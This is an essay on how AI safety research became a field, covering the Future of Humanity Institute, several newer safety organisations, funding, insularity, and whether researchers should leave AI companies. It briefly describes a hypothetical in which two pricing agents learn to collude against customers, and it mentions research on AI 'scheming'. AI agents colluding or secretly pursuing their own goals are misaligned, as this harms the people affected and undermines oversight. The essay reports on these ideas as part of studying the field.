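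Ough judges that AI governance would have emerged without the institute, but later and with fewer trained people. That is plausible, though there is no comparison case that could confirm it. The institute may also have sped up the development of the technology it warned about. Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI, and Ough wonders whether people like him would have been less alert to AI's potential without the book.

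### Failure, completion or dependence on a host

A farewell statement, apparently Bostrom's, describes the institute as having "basically served out its purpose", according to the forum user barkbellowroar (*barkbellowroar's quick takes*). This is partly true, since people could by then do similar work at many other places. But nobody planned the closure the way Weaver had planned the Rockefeller Foundation's exit from molecular biology. Senior staff tried for years to save the institute, and Sandberg believes it could have achieved far more.

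Dependence on a host is the better explanation. The institute had money and applicants, and lacked only permission to spend the money or hire the applicants. This dependence was partly a choice. The governance team left Oxford, and the other staff discussed leaving but valued their connection to the university too much to go. They also discussed moving to the physics faculty or a college, and appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed its research. None of these plans succeeded. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

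In 2005 few people took human extinction seriously as a research subject, and a place at Oxford gave the work respectability that a standalone institute would have struggled to get. By 2020 the staff had written well-known books and had a rich donor, so they needed Oxford's name less, just as its rules were becoming more of a burden.

### Results on the five tests

Here the tests apply to research on existential risk and AI governance, because AI safety as a whole has too many other origins.

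| Test | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training elsewhere | Partial pass | Newcomers can learn at other institutes, but few universities offer degrees in the subject |
| Jobs elsewhere | Pass | Dozens of former staff work in AI companies, think tanks and government |
| Independent journals and societies | Partial pass | Papers appear in journals of philosophy, policy and risk analysis, which the institute never controlled |
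| Outside users | Pass | Officials in Britain and at the United Nations have sought advice from its researchers |
| Open disagreement | Pass, with reservations | Critics of its central claims have published and held posts, but some felt they had to leave the community |

AI safety researchers have had much better job prospects than complexity scientists did. Santa Fe's fellows had to persuade existing departments that they belonged there, whereas fast-growing AI companies wanted people who had already thought about safety. This fits Ben-David and Collins's theory, although the Future of Humanity Institute did nothing to create most of those jobs.

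Some of the sharpest disagreement with Bostrom came from colleagues. Drexler argued in 2019, while at the institute, that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services instead of the single goal-seeking machine that worried Bostrom. David Thorstad, a philosopher in the same faculty as Bostrom, worked at the Global Priorities Institute. His 2023 article in a leading philosophy journal challenged Bostrom's argument that the future is so large that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to survive for 0.8/0.2, or 4, more centuries. Removing this century's risk raises the figure only to 5, because the later risks remain. Defenders of Bostrom's view answer that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, in which case surviving this century would be worth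 far more.

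## AI safety organisations built around one problem

Several younger organisations have each focused on one problem, unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, which moved from topic to topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation works on how AI systems interact with one another. Principles of Intelligence brings scientists from other subjects into AI safety, and Timaeus studies how training shapes a model's internal structure. All three began as standalone organisations in the 2020s, so they are too young to be judged by most of the five tests. People already disagree sharply about where such groups should work and whether they have enough time.

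### Conflict and cooperation among AI systems

Suppose two shops each use an AI agent to set prices. Each agent obeys its owner and passes every safety test when tested alone. After a few weeks, each has learned that the other immediately matches any price cut, so neither cuts prices and customers pay more. Nobody asked for this, and the companies that built the agents would find no fault by examining either one alone.

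The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, started in 2021 to deal with problems of this kind. It wants people to be able to control how far AI systems cooperate, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*. More cooperation is not always better, because it can harm others, such as the shops' customers.

Until recently, no organisation worked mainly on the safety of groups of AI agents. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the company's work of the past decade as making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. A company can test its own model but has no control over a rival's. Most groups of agents also still belong to a single owner, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* points out, so the harder case of interaction between agents with different owners is only now appearing.

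Company researchers did help to start the subject, however. Thore Graepel, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, co-wrote two of its founding papers and later became a trustee, according to the foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. Allan Dafoe, who had set up the AI governance programme at Oxford, was the lead author of both papers.

The foundation began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. Its staff work remotely from four European countries. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced its first chief executive in September 2026, in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. The foundation's earliest grant was $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). In 2024 it awarded another £657,000 and chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*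 (Tilli, 2025). If these fellows stay in the subject, they could one day teach it at universities.

Tilli grants that it is too early to judge most of this work. An early sign is that 74% of attendees at the 2024 summer school said they felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Visitors to the Innovation Labs that Hawk and colleagues tested were also pleased, but their number of co-authors grew no faster than anyone else's.

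Outsiders made more visible use of a contest the foundation ran in 2024. Entrants designed AI agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar agents in situations such as bargaining, and 197 participants made 878 submissions. The contest used Concordia, software from Google DeepMind. In June 2026 the foundation, DeepMind and other partners offered up to $10 million for research on large populations of agents with different owners, in grants of up to $1 million each (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Google's charitable arm supports the call, so a company that makes AI agents is now helping to fund work on a problem its own researchers had mostly not studied.

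### Bringing other sciences into AI safety

Principles of Intelligence was formerly called PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems. Its founders thought that people who study brains, evolution or markets know things about intelligent behaviour that could help make AI safe. Biology departments rarely hire people to study AI, and AI companies mostly want engineers, so a neuroscientist who wanted to work on AI safety had nowhere obvious to apply. The organisation runs a fellowship of about three months that pairs researchers from these fields with mentors in AI safety.

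One fellow, Aron Vallinder, worked with Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind on how habits of cooperation develop among AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the project in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. The agents played a game in which the receiver of a gift gains more than the giver loses. After each round of games, the agents with the best scores survived, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up far better off than populations of GPT-4o, another 2024 model, and testing a single agent would not have shown the difference.

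The organisation's best-known result came in 2024 from Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who was then an affiliate, and colleagues. They imagined a machine that is always in one of three hidden states and prints letters with probabilities that depend on the state. Someone who sees only the letters can estimate the probability of each state and update the estimates by Bayes' rule after every letter. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they correspond to a point inside a triangle. For some machines, the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the next letter, and found the same fractal in a simple projection of its internal activity. The network had learned to track the hidden states from the letters alone.

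The theory behind this, computational mechanics, came from the physicist James Crutchfield, who had also tested the edge-of-chaos idea at Santa Fe. Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers later founded the research organisation Simplex to develop the approach. In this case a short stay did lead to lasting work in the new subject, but they had to set up their own employer.

### How training shapes a model

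Timaeus studies how models that give the same answers in every test can learn different ways of producing them during training. One model may learn a general rule, for example, while another learns a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Timaeus's director, Jesse Hoogland, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that he wanted to know when a test result predicts how a model will behave in use (*Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, 2024).

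AI companies train and test models but have had less reason to study the mathematics that connects training to testing, and the mathematicians who knew it had little reason to work on AI safety. Daniel Murfet, the research director of Timaeus, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on AI safety.

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives each possible solution to a learning problem a score. Leaving out smaller terms, the score is:

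score = n × L + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ is its complexity. A solution has a low λ if many slightly different settings of the model work almost equally well. An ideal learner that follows Bayes' rule favours the solution with the lowest score. In a made-up example, a shortcut has an error of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, while the general rule has an error of 0.45 and a complexity of 30.

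| Training examples | Score of the shortcut | Score of the general rule | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 657 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,776 | General rule |

With little data, the learner uses the shortcut because it is simpler. As the data increases, the shortcut's extra errors outweigh that advantage and the learner switches. A test on the early model would therefore give little information about the later one.

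Engineers don't train models by applying Bayes' rule to every possible setting, so the theory might not apply to the models they do train. In its first progress report, Timaeus listed this as a main uncertainty, along with whether anyone could estimate λ for large models. A reader of the organisation's launch announcement complained that researchers often call a sudden drop in error a "phase transition" without showing what changed inside the model.

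The results since then are encouraging. In one experiment, as the number of training tasks grew, memorising them eventually became too complex for the model to learn. In another, estimates of λ revealed distinct stages as small models learned to sort lists. Timaeus acknowledged that correct predictions about toy models were not enough, and according to Murfet's posts, the team then extended its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. This shows that the measurements are feasible at a useful size, but not yet that they can make a commercial model safer.

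Timaeus did this on a modest budget. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling $1,557,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. By early 2026 Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, and a job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum offered contractors $50 to $100 an hour.

### A merger and a very large grant

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute to found a new non-profit, at first called Sequent and now Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the government institute's chief scientist, leads the research. The merger is the clearest sign that outsiders valued Timaeus's work, although those outsiders are now colleagues of its leaders.

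Resolution expects to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders argue that small non-profits can't afford the engineers, computing power and security they now need, and that ideas from separate groups should be combined. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight, Irving's subject, might supply that aim. The founders also want to work on computational mechanics, and mention Simplex as another growing organisation.

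Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, agreed to give Resolution up to $160 million, about a hundred times its January 2025 grants to Timaeus. Of this, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the researchers need, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant process took six weeks. Coefficient's chief executive called the grant the organisation's biggest for technical AI safety so far (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026).

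Resolution has no host that could freeze its hiring, as Oxford did to Bostrom's institute, but Coefficient is its only funder for now and could close it by withdrawing support. The founders want to put the few people best placed to do this work in one building, an arrangement close to the fully connected network in Zollman's model. They plan to give each research director considerable freedom over topics and hiring, so that one team's disappointing results need not end another's work.

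### A company institute and a grant programme

Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 by combining three of its teams. One tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, another studies how people use them, and the third follows their effects on jobs and the economy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute. Its first hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind who will lead work on AI and the rule of law.

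The institute can use information that only the builders of advanced AI have. Anthropic can examine what workers ask its models to do, rather than relying on surveys as an outside economist might. The company promises to report candidly, but it could break that promise because it announced no separate board or budget for the institute. At least one critic has already found the institute's work useful. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, linked to its page on self-improving AI systems when explaining why such systems are dangerous.

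The Alignment Project, by contrast, supports researchers where they already work. It funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans, and the programme made 60 awards after expert review. By then, total funding had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to the first 60.

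One award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour. One of their questions is how an AI system should behave if its designers can make it forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. As with Weaver's grants in molecular biology, the money can quickly change what established scientists work on without requiring them to change jobs, but these professors' posts are still in economics and physics.

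OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back the programme. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI justifies the gift by saying that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are worth pursuing outside the leading companies. Several members of the team that ran the programme left to help found Resolution.

### Is AI safety research insular?

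The same names recur across these organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports fellows at Principles of Intelligence, some of whose mentors work at Google DeepMind. Coefficient Giving funded Timaeus and now funds Resolution. This overlap may only mean that a few people do most of the work in a small field, but it could also mean that they are mainly convincing each other.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines the AI safety community's epistemic culture, the habits by which it produces knowledge and decides what to trust. The paper traces the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then examines four ways they develop and spread: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Someone might read about existential risk on a forum, get career advice based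 on it, and then enter a contest that rewards work on it.

The study describes the community in detail but doesn't measure its size or isolation. It also leaves out the parallel community that works on present-day harms such as discrimination, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than neighbouring fields. In a talk at Princeton on the same research, Ahmed said that members had spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. That gives them influence, a concern in critiques such as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, but it also exposes them to employers and colleagues who don't share their views.

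*Mind the Gap!* (Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, 2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were between people in the same community. About 5% of the papers supplied over 85% of the links between the two communities, and removing a few of the best-connected people from the network sharply increased the separation.

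The 80% is less striking than it looks, because many collaborations would stay within one community even if people chose partners at random. The share would be half if the two communities were equally large, and 68% if one were four times as large as the other. The concentration of links in a few papers is more worrying, because contact between the communities could end if a handful of people changed jobs. The study is about the gap between safety and ethics, and is weaker evidence of how isolated safety researchers are from the rest of computer science. It also leaves out anyone who publishes only on forums.

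According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the AI researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences. Some said that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others didn't know how to write papers for those conferences or were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep rediscovering existing methods.

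Funding may narrow the range of ideas further. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for transformative AI. Transformer also describes close personal ties between funders, non-profits and companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says research on models' inner workings is popular partly because grant-makers and Anthropic's leaders like it. However, Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so it has funded some criticism of itself.

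In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers wanted the animals to succeed and read too much into a few striking signs. Summerfield's team warned that safety researchers who expect AI to misbehave could make the same mistake. The team takes the risk of scheming seriously and wants stricter experiments. Its members could make this criticism while working for a government body devoted to AI security, whereas a closed school of thought would probably have been less welcoming.

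Defenders reply that the usual channels are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the leading edge of AI is like three years elsewhere. Forums can provide detailed criticism within days. This is a fair reason to publish early, but researchers can still submit the same work to a conference. Some people in the field evidently want formal review as well, since the new Alignment Journal has begun inviting submissions.

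The answer also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, work on bias and privacy is safety research, and the division that Roytburg and Miller measured is between two parts of a single field. Adopting the definition would not get the two groups to read each other's papers, but it might make it harder for a funder to ignore one of them.

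### Inside or outside the companies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the concern. Employees can therefore criticise their industry without leaving, though it is less clear whether the criticism changes what their employers do.

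On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, called on employees who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced models. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to release. He thinks the companies' leaders talk about the dangers but act as if they had no choice. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

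Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design and has an award from the Alignment Project. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it now lacked time and people. His recruiting doesn't make his argument wrong, but a researcher who accepts the argument still has to ask whether LawZero's approach will work.

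*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) similarly argues that competition leads each company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that evaluates companies' AI systems. Such an evaluator can publish findings that a company's own staff might struggle to release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through research for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start.

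The case for staying at an AI company is strongest for work that can only be done there. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic's employees train Claude, whereas an outsider can only recommend how it should behave.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a broader case against mass resignations. He would prefer a global pause in AI development, but wants a plan in case governments don't agree to one. In his scenario, a company that takes safety seriously and is six months ahead of a reckless rival could stop just short of superintelligence and spend those months on safety research, with help from very capable AI systems. The result would depend on how good its safety team was. If the best people had resigned, he argues, the company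 would waste the time, and their resignations might have done almost nothing to bring a pause closer.

Alexander's plan works only if the company's leaders stop while they are ahead, even as investors and rivals press them to continue. Bengio doubts that they would. Neither can point to a past case, because no company has yet been in that position. They disagree partly about how many people would have to leave before a company slowed down, and partly about whether those who stayed could hold its leaders to their word.

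Independence from AI companies is also a matter of degree. Resolution's founders decided against joining a company because they "might need to yell" if alignment proves too hard. They also think most safety research at the companies has settled on too few ideas, most of which rely on experiments alone. But they want access to the most advanced models, which companies may refuse to share with any group that lacks strong security, and that security is one reason they need so much money. Theorists such as Bergemann and Morris can do more without a company's permission, but someone eventually has to test their ideas on a real system.

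### Whether there is time for a field

The fields in Snodin and Kinniment's sample took a median of 18 years to form, but Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. If it does, most students now entering AI safety will finish their training too late to help.

The founders plan to speed up the work by having researchers share a building, where they can talk every day. Groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years. The founders also expect AI to do much of the research. When they launched in June 2026, they pointed out that AI agents could now run experiments and that AI had just disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems have since solved other famous problems.

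It is easier to check a solution to a clearly stated problem than a choice of which problem matters. The founders concede that AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at judging which problems matter, and that some of the systems' mistakes will be very hard to catch. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, on these difficulties. They propose to test every result both against a mathematical theory and in experiments, so that one test may catch an error the other misses. This is sensible, but a weak theory and a badly chosen experiment could both miss the same error.

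Grants such as those of the Alignment Project also save time, because they fund people who are already trained, such as professors of economics. Bengio would rather gain time by slowing AI down, and Alexander agrees that a pause lasting decades would be best if governments could be persuaded. A long pause would give universities time to train successors in the usual way.

Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is a reason to keep training people. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 60% chance that it will arrive within five years. A programme that needs ten years to produce experienced researchers would then probably be useless, but there is a 40% chance that superintelligence will arrive later, and in that case there could be a serious shortage of researchers if every donor had paid only for quick results.

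Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers from elsewhere may leave beginners with fewer teachers. They hope other organisations will train newcomers and have asked for ideas about how to help.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is still training researchers. It announced new doctoral fellows in February 2026 and held another summer school later that year, according to its list of recent activities. A student starting a doctorate now will probably finish around 2030. In April the foundation was looking for a chief executive who could reconsider its plans, because advanced AI agents were arriving much sooner than its founders had expected.
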